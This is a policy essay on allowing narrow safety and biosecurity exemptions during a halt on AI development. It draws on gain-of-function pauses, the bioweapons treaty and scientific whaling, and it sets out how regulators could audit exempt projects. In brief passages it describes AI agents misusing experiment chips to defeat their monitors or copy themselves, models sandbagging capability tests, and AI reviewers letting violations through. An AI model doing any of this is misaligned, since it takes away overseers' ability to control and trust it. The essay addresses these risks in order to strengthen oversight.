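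OpenAI built a specialised model for life sciences research, GPT-Rosalind, and released it to selected businesses in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that customers needed a legitimate research purpose and strong security controls. Since September, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI has a separate access tier for its general models and asks applicants to describe their organisation and intended uses, according to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

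OpenAI also pays for some defensive work. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists DNA screening, early detection, epidemic modelling and public health measures among the projects the company wants to sponsor. Most of these projects belong at the safe end of the ranking. OpenAI's partners also include CEPI and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs and tests possible treatments for emerging threats.

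A regulator can save time by using these programmes to check who an applicant is. Membership shouldn't count as an exemption, though, because the companies assess whether a user is trustworthy, and a trustworthy user can still propose a project that raises total risk. The companies also have a financial incentive to approve users, because they sell them access.

Access controls work only when someone can decide who gets the model. Forkast points out that anyone can download Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. To make misuse harder, its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, but someone who has that data can train the model further. Axios also reported that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data. For developers of specialised tools, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter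 and Butchello, 2026) describes managed access, which gives suitable users access without releasing the tool to everyone.

If a halt exempts the training of a specialised biological model, the permission should specify the training data as well as the amount of compute. A small model trained on hazardous data could be more dangerous than a much larger one trained without it.

### The funding pause of 2014

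American officials have already halted research while exempting protective work, though the halt covered laboratory experiments rather than AI. It grew out of a dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that researchers working on the virus then stopped voluntarily for about a year. A series of accidents at government laboratories revived the worry in 2014, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax.

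On 17 October 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread through the air. It asked researchers who already had public or private funding for such experiments to pause them voluntarily. Researchers could still study naturally occurring viruses, unless the tests were likely to make the viruses more dangerous.

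The head of the funding agency could make an exception if the research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The pause stopped 21 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH later allowed ten of them to resume, five on influenza and five on MERS.

The MERS projects show how a reasonable definition can cover work it shouldn't. Scientists needed animals in which to test treatments, and sometimes had to adapt the virus to those animals first. Adapting the virus made it more harmful to a mammal, which met the definition even if the adapted virus was no more dangerous to people.

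Nearly half of the projects won exceptions, which could mean that the definition was too broad or that NIH was generous because it was ruling on projects it had already chosen to fund. Either explanation fits the numbers, which is a good reason for a regulator to publish the grounds for each exception and to keep the decision away from anyone with a stake in the project.

The pause lasted just over three years. An advisory board of scientists and security experts drew on a risk assessment more than 1,000 pages long and concluded in 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and NIH lifted the pause that December, when its parent department adopted a review framework.

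Under that framework, a project to enhance a potential pandemic pathogen had to meet eight criteria. The pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, the benefits had to justify the risks, and there had to be no equally effective method that was less dangerous. The researchers also had to be able to work safely and share their results responsibly. The review did not cover disease surveillance or vaccine production. The framework thus exempted the safer uses as a category and required individual review of the dangerous ones, and the same division would suit an AI halt.

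Its weakness was that funding agencies chose which projects to refer, and by 2022 the department's reviewers had considered only three. Careful review achieves little if the people who select the cases have reasons to send very few.

### The order of 2025 and the policy of 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", covering any infectious agent or toxin, where the earlier one covered only three kinds of virus. The University of Maine's *Research Compliance* quotes the NIH notice, under which the agency would end funding for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest until a new policy was in force. The order allowed 120 days to write that policy, but it took more than 14 months.

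Tuberculosis researchers were among the hardest hit. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 affected tuberculosis awards, 12 of them in a category that covers resistance to treatment. An NIH official flagged another 172 awards, on various subjects, for possible suspension. In September 2026, 40 projects were still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics described in the report object that tuberculosis is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

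The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier frameworks in July. It bans federal funding for research that aims for, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, if the research could also seriously harm society. It also bans creating mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules. An independent body will review projects that might meet the policy's definition of high-risk research, normally within 90 days. To catch projects that researchers fail to report, the body may check up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no such concern.

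Urgency matters less than it did in 2014. Agency heads can ask for a review within 30 days if a project's benefits exceed its risks and it is either needed for a declared emergency or critical to national security. This speeds up the decision but doesn't create an exception, because the reviewers must still find that the project falls outside the ban. Research towards medical countermeasures gets some protection, since assessors should weigh that benefit when they consider the harm to society.

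The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who supports stricter controls, thinks it could turn out either too permissive or too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Both complaints arise because nobody knows how officials will interpret the vague phrase "significant negative societal consequences".

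Two gaps make the policy a poor substitute for an AI rule. It doesn't ban purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The ban applies once somebody proposes to make the agent, but an AI regulator has to decide before the model produces the design. The policy also works by withholding federal money, while private companies do nearly all frontier AI development. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that federal policy mostly doesn't cover privately funded research.

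### Protective purposes in the Biological Weapons Convention

Governments have argued for half a century about which biological work counts as defensive. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has nearly 190 member states. Article I forbids them to develop or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Vaccines count as prophylactic, and masks and detectors as protective.

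The treaty's wording lets a laboratory keep a small sample of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a tonne of it would be hard to justify. The type and amount of material must therefore fit the stated purpose. A separate clause bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use, and it has no exception for protective purposes. The treaty has no inspectors, and negotiations to add verification collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

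The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it ran through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. A real defensive programme, known as Problem 5, served as cover for the offensive work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible. Vaccine research and weapons research use many of the same people, buildings and organisms, so outsiders could not tell from any one laboratory whether the Soviet Union was developing weapons.

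The American projects that the *New York Times* disclosed in September 2001 are harder to judge. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, filled with harmless material, to see how well it worked. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists could do so unnoticed, and had produced only harmless bacteria in it. The Pentagon also planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine protected against it.

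Officials said all three projects were defensive, and there is no good evidence that the United States intended to attack anyone. But government lawyers disagreed about the bomblet. One side could argue that a copy built for testing wasn't designed for hostile use, and the other that a bomblet is a weapon whatever its builder intends. The United States had also left the projects out of the annual declarations that treaty members make to reassure one another. A country that discovered the projects could reasonably have suspected an offensive programme and expanded its own.

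The anthrax plan was the best justified of the three because it concerned a published strain and a vaccine that American soldiers were already receiving. The bomblet could improve estimates of a threat, but it was less directly linked to a protective measure.

An AI exemption could adopt the treaty's requirement that the purpose justify the type and quantity of work. For a model, quantity might mean the number of designs it produces or the range of organisms it covers. The exemption should also prohibit some work even when its purpose is protective, just as the treaty bans weapons. The clearest candidate is designing an agent that can spread through a population and is more dangerous than any already known.

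### What an applicant should have to show

Any biosecurity application must pass the general test for net risk reduction, but estimates of its benefits will be especially uncertain. Four requirements would make these estimates easier to judge.

The applicant should name the threat, including the pathogen or toxin and the people at risk. "Future pandemics" is too broad, since applicants could claim that almost any biology project helps with them. If the threat doesn't exist yet, the applicant needs evidence that somebody else could plausibly create it, such as the published strain in the anthrax case.

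A project also needs a way to turn its result into protection that people actually receive. Suppose a project to predict vaccine-resistant viruses has a 50 percent chance of being right. If it is right, a manufacturer has a 40 percent chance of developing a new vaccine, which then has a 25 percent chance of reaching enough people in time. The chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5 percent. If success would lower catastrophic risk by one percentage point, the expected benefit is 0.05 points, and the project does not qualify if it adds more risk than that.

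Now suppose a DNA-screening project has an 80 percent chance of working, and suppliers have a 75 percent chance of adopting it if it does. Even if success would lower risk by only 0.2 points, the expected benefit is 0.12 points, more than twice that of the previous example. These figures are invented, but dangerous research often needs more steps to succeed before it reduces risk, and reviewers should lower their estimate for each step that nobody has funded.

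The applicant should explain why a less dangerous method would not be enough. In the older debate over gain-of-function research, some critics suggested computer modelling as a safer alternative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. With current AI, the modelling may itself produce a dangerous design, so a regulator should also ask about safer ways to do the modelling. A team might use a weaker model, a harmless relative of the pathogen, or samples already collected.

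Finally, the application should say who will hold the results, where, and for how long. Under the American policy, plans for reducing risk cover cybersecurity, physical access to laboratories and warnings to journals before publication. An AI project needs the same controls for its prompts, outputs and trained models, because a model trained for the project can produce the dangerous results again after researchers delete them. In the Microsoft case, an independent organisation holds the sensitive data and vets the people who ask for it.

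A team might want to use an unreleased model, without its biology safeguards, to predict which flu viruses the current vaccine won't stop. The threat is specific, and there is already a way to use the predictions, since the World Health Organization recommends strains for flu vaccines twice a year and manufacturers follow its advice. A regulator could approve the project for viruses already collected from patients, provided the results go only to the organisation's advisers until they have chosen the strains. If the team also wanted the model to invent viruses that would escape the vaccine, the regulator should refuse that part, because vaccine makers can't prepare for every imagined strain and the list would be most useful to someone who wanted to make one.

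## Checking that exempt work is what it claims to be

A team with permission to make predictions about flu viruses taken from patients could quietly use the same model to design new viruses. After approving a project, a regulator therefore has to keep checking whether the team is doing the declared work, whether it is also doing something else, and whether the work has the promised effect.

Inspectors can confirm declared work fairly reliably by repeating some of it. Ruling out undeclared work is harder, because they have to account for every chip and every use of a model. Judging a project's effect is hardest, since a team can do exactly what it promised and still discover a cheaper way to train models.

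Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 methods for checking that a country is obeying a ban on AI research, and deliberately leaves open which research to ban. Eight are for finding or deterring secret projects, 12 for organisations that have declared themselves, five for monitoring known chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and techniques from spreading. Exempt projects are relatively easy to check because inspectors already know the team, the building and the chips. The table below lists the nine methods that suit them best. The weaknesses are Scher's, except in the row on whistleblowers, where Scher names none.

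| Method | What it can reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registering plans in advance | Accidental violations, and later departures from the plan | Nobody can predict well where research will lead |
| Records on request | Contradictions between notes, code and chip use | Weaker evidence than an auditor on site |
| Resident auditors | Daily work that doesn't match the plan | Companies will probably accept them less readily than record-keeping |
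| Automated code review | Forbidden experiments in code, logs and documents | Hard to prove that every review took place and that the reviewing AI did it properly |
| Signed staff attestations | Little directly, but signers can't later plead ignorance | Ineffective against a highly competent cheat |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and hidden purposes | Someone has to know and be willing to speak |
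| Checks on what models are used for | Models that are doing forbidden research | Users or models can disguise the work, and unmonitored chips escape |
| Review before publication | Forbidden results that are about to spread | Researchers who share code publicly would have to change their habits |
| Tests for unexplained capability gains | Progress that approved work can't account for | Models may recognise the tests, and nobody can predict normal gains well |

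### Confirming the declared work

Before starting, the team registers what it will test, which model, machines and code it will use, and how many chip-hours the work will take. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations, but it also makes violations harder to excuse. If a registered interpretability project turns out to have trained a new model, the documents will show whether the regulator misjudged the plan or the team departed from it.

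Ethics boards and drug regulators already review research plans in advance, usually slowly. Scher thinks automation could make reviews of AI research plans much faster. Speed matters during a halt because many experiments on existing models take days, and a committee that meets once a month would delay them for longer than they take to run.

Larsen and Dean describe the log a company would need. For each research job, it lists the owner, the type of chip, the time, the chip-hours, the code and the datasets. It also identifies any AI agent that started the job and any jobs or agents the job started in turn. An inspector could then trace a training run back to its origin even if one agent had asked another to launch it.

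A company could still invent entries. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors can rerun declared jobs and compare the results with the company's records. If a laboratory falsifies 20 of 1,000 logged jobs, inspectors who rerun 150 at random have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one false entry. They have to allow for small differences between runs, and repeating the largest jobs would be expensive. Even so, a modest number of random checks makes falsifying records very risky. Scher also suggests a cryptographically signed history of the code, which would stop the company from rewriting it unnoticed before an inspection.

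Outsiders who rely on written questions learn much less. A METR employee writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, for METR's Frontier Risk Report, the evaluators sent companies a questionnaire and had to show how each question related to misalignment. They couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and because the companies could redact what they liked, for months only a few people at METR could discuss the material. The employee's friend compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about any known unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

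Resident auditors can avoid these problems if they have the right to ask open questions, look up records themselves and consult outside experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Scher and colleagues point out that American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector on site, and a regulator could set the same condition for the riskiest exempt experiments.

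Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. This is close to what an exemption needs, but the plan is voluntary. A regulator should make such access a condition of the exemption, so that a company can't withdraw it when the evaluators become inconvenient.

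### Ruling out undeclared work

Accurate records can still be incomplete. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies could evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody is effectively monitoring. This includes even rules that never mention compute, such as a waiting period before a company uses its new model for research.

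Inspectors therefore need an account of all the company's chips, including those that serve customers. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, the company converts its chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and breaks the total down by use. It includes idle chips, so the total should match the hardware the company has. About every two weeks, it publishes the result with an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects from the research it doesn't count as capability work, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. An independent auditor checks the whole disclosure.

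Larsen and Dean want companies to publish these figures where false statements bring real penalties, for instance in their financial reports. Chief executives who could be liable for an error would have a strong reason to investigate their own staff.

They acknowledge that the basic version wouldn't withstand determined cheating. They worry most about companies using outside compute and misclassifying capability research, both of which can happen without anyone explicitly lying. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with additional measures.

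An error of that size matters much more in a halt than in the proposed slowdown. Suppose the error is 6 percent of all compute, and all of that goes to capability research. By Gan's square-root formula, the hidden work would raise capability progress from 55 to 65 percent of its usual speed under a 15 percent cap, and from zero to 35 percent in a halt. A regulator who relied on the chip accounts alone could miss this added progress.

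Chip accounts also reveal little about what a model is doing while it runs. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one isn't doing forbidden research. To check for forbidden research, inspectors could use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read users' requests, the model's answers and its use of tools. AI companies already use classifiers to catch misuse. Scher thinks companies could fairly easily add AI research to the uses they forbid, but would find it very difficult to prove to outsiders that the monitoring covers everything.

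Monitoring also takes compute. At OpenAI's overhead of about 20 percent, monitoring exempt research that used 25 percent of a laboratory's compute would take another 5 percent. If a halt had freed half of the laboratory's chips, it would have enough compute for both.

An AI reviewer could read all of the researchers' new code, experiment logs and internal documents. To protect trade secrets, it would report to inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research. The reviewer must be competent, resistant to manipulation, and free of goals that would lead it to let violations through. An exempt team's own model should never review that team's code, and inspectors should regularly insert examples of forbidden work to test whether the reviewer detects them.

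Employees can reveal the purpose of an experiment when it isn't clear from the code. Two laboratories could run the same experiment, one to understand a fault and the other to prepare its next product. An employee who had heard managers discuss the product would know which purpose the experiment served. Scher considers whistleblowers among the most useful sources for exposing secret projects, and they should be at least as useful for exposing secret purposes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in a successful case, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would void any contract that forbids employees to report violations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

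A company can also have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way or planned. Scher bases this on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law that makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their company's accounts and punishes false statements. A dishonest company could choose people who know nothing about such research, so the regulator should pick the signers and include engineers who run the chips.

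Signed statements and whistleblowers become less useful as AI agents take over the research. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven work used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If a few people supervise thousands of agents, few colleagues will notice that a project has changed direction.

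The agents could even switch to other work without anyone deciding that they should. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that agents might use chips meant for experiments to study how to defeat their monitors or copy themselves to other machines. They recommend that developers have tools to detect such misuse before agents do most of the engineering. Without these tools, every employee could in good faith sign a false statement about the work.

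### How much research fits on eight chips

Even excellent chip accounting has a limit, because some of the most valuable discoveries in AI needed very little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama and DeepSeek, two families of open models. For each improvement, Barnett totaled the operations in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. About half of the improvements would have been possible on no more than eight H100 chips.

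The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, is one example. Its inventors trained all the models in their paper, "Attention Is All You Need", on one machine with eight older chips. If an H100 chip performs 10^15 operations a second, eight of them could do the computing for every experiment in the paper in about an hour and a half.

The 36 improvements are only a sample, and the estimates could err in either direction. Barnett couldn't count failed experiments or later tests at larger scale, so the researchers used more compute than the figures suggest. But they had little reason to save compute, and might have managed with less under a strict limit. The sample also leaves out closed models and all later stages of training. The hardware used for these discoveries was roughly doubling each year, and if that continued, a typical discovery in 2028 would use about 1,000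 H100s.

Still, a regulator can't assume that small experiments are harmless. The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and half of Barnett's sample needed no more than eight. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight. Researchers could also hide a small experiment among a laboratory's declared work. Suppose the exempt projects use 10,000 H100s in total, and each disclosure describes 30 projects, chosen with probability proportional to their compute. A project on eight chips would have about a 2.4 percent chance of appearing in any one disclosure. With a new disclosure every two weeks, it would take about 19 months on average to appear.

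Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, treat activities that need little computation as negligible. This sensibly keeps the rules simple during a slowdown, when the large permitted programme will produce most of the progress anyway, but in a halt a few clever experiments could account for most of the progress. A regulator should therefore choose some projects for inspection regardless of size, and have someone read the code of even the smallest ones.

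However, using a new method on a frontier model takes more than discovering it. Scher cites reports from AI developers that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them with much more compute before relying on them. Inspectors can see those larger tests. To use a hidden discovery in a large training run, a company also has to put it into the code for that run.

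This is why Scher recommends checking the code of training runs for unfamiliar methods. Under the draft agreement, larger runs could use only techniques on an approved list. A halt could apply the same rule to every exempt training run, and to the first runs after the halt ends. Together, chip accounting and an approved list can make a discovery made on eight chips much harder to exploit, though they can't stop a company from making it.

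This protection is weaker against a group with its own secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. The group could use its chips both to run AI systems that think up experiments and to run the experiments themselves. Before AI systems could do research, such a group would also have needed rare human experts, whom intelligence agencies could watch.

### Judging what the work achieves

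Even if inspectors are satisfied that a team did exactly what it declared, the project could still be capability work relabelled as risk-reducing work. The team could describe its experiments honestly but give a misleading account of why they matter. A reviewer then has to judge what the project will probably achieve, and will sometimes approve capability work or reject work that would have reduced risk.

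Suppose 20 of 200 exempt projects are relabelled. A review catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the correctly labelled ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

Although the review sounds accurate, more than half of its 34 flags are wrong. Honest projects far outnumber relabelled ones, so mistakes on even a small share of honest projects produce more flags than all the relabelled projects do. If only four of the 200 projects were relabelled, about three of the 23 flags would be right.

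A flag should therefore lead to a closer look, not a penalty. If a second investigation confirmed 90 percent of the relabelled projects that were flagged and cleared 90 percent of the honest ones, it would stop about 14 relabelled projects and two honest ones. If the regulator instead shut down everything the first review flagged, it would stop a tenth of the honest safety research. Westover and Sheffield would rather wrongly count harmless work as capability research than make the opposite mistake, and for the largest or most dangerous projects that is probably right. For a cheap study of an existing model, it would be better to let the team continue while the investigation runs.

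Companies will put the most effort into disguising the work they value most, so the four missed projects are more worrying than four typical ones. Companies will also learn which descriptions pass, so a review that catches 80 percent of relabelled projects in its first month may catch far fewer after a year. The regulator could measure the review's catch rate by paying former capability researchers to write disguised applications and counting how many get through. Nobody has published such a measurement for AI research, and the 80 and 10 percent figures here are invented.

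Testing models can catch some of what reviewers miss. During a halt, a model should improve only as much as its approved modifications explain. If an audited model suddenly becomes much better at AI research, someone has probably improved its training, data or software. A company might train its model to underperform on these tests, so the AI Futures Project suggests that automated auditors also search the company's research for signs of this.

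Scher treats a surprising score only as a reason to investigate, since nobody can say precisely how much improvement a given change should produce. A normal score is even weaker evidence of compliance than a surprising score is of a violation, because a laboratory could find a better training method and save it for after the halt without changing the capability of any existing model.

Review before publication can stop such a method from spreading. The team sends its results to the regulator, which checks them for forbidden discoveries before anyone else sees them. One precedent Scher cites is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the American government keep some patent applications secret. Review works for a team that wants to publish, but a team that has found something valuable may prefer to keep it secret. For that case, the AI Futures Project proposes nearly the opposite approach.

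### Making companies publish exempt work

Under the AI Futures Project's plan for published safety research, companies publish what they do with their safety compute, whatever it turns out to be. Auditors only have to check that companies have published everything, so the regulator doesn't have to separate safety research from capability research.

Invented figures can illustrate the incentive. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and would reveal a more efficient way to train models. The method is worth $50 million to the company if its rivals don't have it, but only $5 million if they do. If the company can present the experiment as safety research and keep the result secret, it makes $40 million. If it has to publish, it loses $5 million, so it has no reason to run the experiment.

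The group would introduce the rule in stages:

1. Companies have to devote about 5 percent of their compute to published safety research, or donate it to outside safety organisations.
2. They publish the results of every job that runs on this compute, and all the code except for parts on a list of approved exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
3. Researchers who want to withhold more can appeal to independent auditors, who see the full records. The auditors may grant the request, but they must make sure that any capability progress still comes out.
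4. The government adjusts the rules until the research produces real safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raises the share to, say, 25 percent.

The low starting share limits the damage if the rules don't work, and the increase to 25 percent depends on evidence from the first stage. A regulator who allowed 25 percent from the first day of a halt would skip the trial meant to justify it, which is a good reason to run the trial before any allowance is used up. The AI Futures Project also recommends starting such trials early.

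When a team asks to withhold part of its code from publication, an auditor still has to make the difficult judgment of whether that part contains capability progress. But the auditor judges a few requests instead of every project, and thousands of outside researchers can examine the rest. The METR employee writing on Planned Obsolescence singles out researchers at competing companies, who have the most relevant expertise and a strong reason to report violations.

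The incentive not to relabel work is weaker in some situations. A company would still profit from the experiment if the published method were worth $15 million to it because it owned far more chips than its rivals. Staff also gain experience that doesn't appear in the published code. The group designed the rule for a slowdown, in which companies may do some capability research openly. In a halt, a safety project may be the only way to keep a valuable research team together, so a company might relabel work even if it expected no advantage from the results.

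Requiring publication would harm some safety research, partly because companies would keep their best code out of it. Publishing a test's questions also lets developers train models on the answers, and publishing the details of a monitoring system could help a model get around it. A company might also be slow to investigate embarrassing failures if it had to publish what it found.

Defensive security and biosecurity work can't be published in full, because the results may include a working attack on a water system or changes that help a virus escape a vaccine. A regulator could instead show the work only to vetted experts from rival companies that are also under the halt. This would limit that danger, as well as the spread of capability discoveries to developers outside the halt. The company that did the work would still lose most of its private advantage, but fewer people would read the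 work, so fewer would notice if something was wrong.

### Auditors who estimate spillover

The AI Futures Project describes an alternative to publication that it considers competitive. Auditors would check the work and estimate its spillover into capabilities, and the government would adjust the safety share according to the size of the capability gains.

| | Publication | Auditors who estimate spillover |
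|---|---|---|
| What auditors have to decide | Whether the company has published everything, and what it may withhold | Whether the work is safety research, and what its capability discoveries are worth |
| What discourages relabelling | Rivals get the results | Auditors may detect it, and the government may reduce the share |
| Best suited to | Research with no secret methods or dangerous results | Research on the newest models, security and biology |
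| Most likely failure | Companies avoid their best code, and discoveries spread | Auditors underestimate the gains, or the company influences them |

To estimate spillover, an auditor could train two small models, one with the new method and one without, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. A 10 percent saving, for example, would be a useful first estimate, but it may be misleading because some methods help much more at large scale than at small scale. A larger test would be more accurate, but by running it the auditor would be doing the company's development work. Auditors should therefore keep their tests small, withhold the results from the company and report a range instead of a single figure.

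Changing the share is a blunt response, since every team in a laboratory would lose compute because of one team's discovery. If a halt requires approval for each project, the regulator can stop that one project or seal its discovery so that the company can't use it. An expiry date on each approval gives the auditors a regular occasion to do this.

Larsen and Dean, writing for the same group in November 2026, moved back towards classification. Their scheme counts compute as spent on capability research if the work improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. They admit that the definition has many borderline cases, but argue that its exact wording matters little as long as nothing outside the capability category can produce large capability gains. Relabelling is harder under this broad definition, because a company can't escape it by pointing to a real safety benefit. But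 a halt that allowed only research outside the category would forbid much alignment research, including most attempts to train models to behave better.

A regulator could use the broad category to decide how closely to check a project, instead of whether to allow it. A project that studies an existing model and has no plausible effect on capabilities would need only registration, logs and occasional reruns. Mixed projects would also have to publish their work or, if publication would be dangerous, let auditors estimate the spillover. A company that refused both would be asking the regulator to trust its own account of what the project does.

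## Preventing exemptions from becoming loopholes

An exemption can keep growing even if a regulator checks every exempt project carefully. Ten approvals in the first month of a halt can become two hundred by the end of the year, each for a reason that seemed sound at the time. Other fields have run exemptions for decades, some of which grew while others shrank almost to nothing.

### Why exemptions widen

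Companies know much more about their projects than reviewers do. Since most research mixes safety and capabilities, a company rarely has to lie to get an exemption. It can describe the part of a project that qualifies and say little about the rest. The AI Futures Project expects companies to put heavy pressure on risk assessors, and thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand it.

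Companies also have a lot of money at stake. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000, so 100,000 of them cost a laboratory about $3.1 billion. If the chips last five years and a halt leaves half of them idle, the laboratory loses about $26 million a month on hardware alone, and it has to keep paying researchers who might otherwise leave. Regulators also have a reason to dislike idle chips, which the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder" because they could make progress very fast once an agreement collapses.

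During a halt, managers can apply for exemptions only for safety work, so a manager who wants to keep a capability team together has a reason to relabel its work as safety work. Managers had no such reason before the halt, so a laboratory's honest record from before the halt is weak evidence of how it will behave once the halt begins.

Reviewers get blamed much more for refusals than for approvals. A refused team can name the method it would have developed, and journalists can interview its members. An approval that wrongly adds 0.05 percentage points of catastrophic risk will almost never cause a catastrophe. A reviewer could make that mistake 20 times, adding about one percentage point of risk in total, and there would still be about a 99 percent chance that none of those approvals causes a catastrophe.

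Appeals make this worse, because only refused applicants appeal. Suppose reviewers wrongly refuse ten projects and wrongly approve ten. If appeals correct eight of the refusals, two wrong refusals and all ten wrong approvals remain. Later applicants can also cite each approval as a precedent.

### Scientific whaling

The international whaling convention of 1946 has an exemption for research. Article VIII lets any member government license its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and set whatever limits on number it "thinks fit". Governments used the exemption sparingly while commercial whaling was legal. According to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, Japan killed 840 whales under such permits in the 31 years before the ban on commercial whaling, or about 27 a year.

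The convention's members adopted that ban in 1982. Japan objected, which freed it from the ban, but withdrew the objection in 1986 and soon began a research programme in the Antarctic. The catch figures in the table come from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*.

| Antarctic seasons | Whales Japan killed per season | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1985/86 to 1986/87 | 1,941 | Commercial, under Japan's objection |
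| 1987/88 to 1994/95 | 241 to 330 | Research permits |
| 1995/96 to 2004/05 | 389 to 452 | Research permits |
| 2005/06 to 2013/14 | 103 to 866 | Research permits, second programme |
| 2014/15 | 0 | None, after a court judgment |
| 2015/16 to 2018/19 | 333 to 335 | Research permits, third programme |

The ban did reduce whaling, since the first research catch was only 14 percent of the last commercial catch. But by 2005/06 the research catch had risen to 45 percent of that last commercial catch, and Japan had added research hunts in the North Pacific and along its own coast. Other countries used Article VIII too. Iceland killed about 90 whales a year under research permits from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by campaign groups.

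Australia sued Japan in 2010 over the second programme, JARPA II. The International Court of Justice ruled on 31 March 2014, and its *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) summarises the judgment. The Court held that a government's own view doesn't determine whether its permits are for research. It then asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

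JARPA II passed the first part but failed the second, by twelve votes to four. The judges accepted that the activities were broadly scientific and that killing whales was not unreasonable in itself, but they objected to the scale. The target of 850 minke whales a year was about double that of the first programme, although the two programmes' aims overlapped considerably. Japan produced no study of whether it could kill fewer whales and collect more data in other ways, and it had started the second programme a year before scientists finished reviewing the first.

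The gap between planned and actual catches also counted against Japan. It planned to take 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, but took only 18 fin whales over seven seasons and no humpbacks. Its catch of minke whales fell as low as 103 in a season. Japan never revised its targets, yet said it could still get meaningful results from the much smaller catch. This suggested that it had never needed the larger one. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which addressed the programme's aims.

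This test suits an AI regulator because it doesn't depend on motives. The Court said that officials may have other reasons for a programme, as long as the research aims alone justify its size. It also allowed selling the meat to pay for research, but not killing extra whales to raise the money. An AI regulator could accept that a laboratory hopes to profit from its safety work and ask only whether the stated research question needs that much compute.

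A team can often calculate how many test cases it needs. To estimate how often a model falsely reports a task as finished, to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence, it needs at most 385 randomly chosen cases. To get within one point, it needs about 9,600. A team that asks to run a million should have to justify the additional cases.

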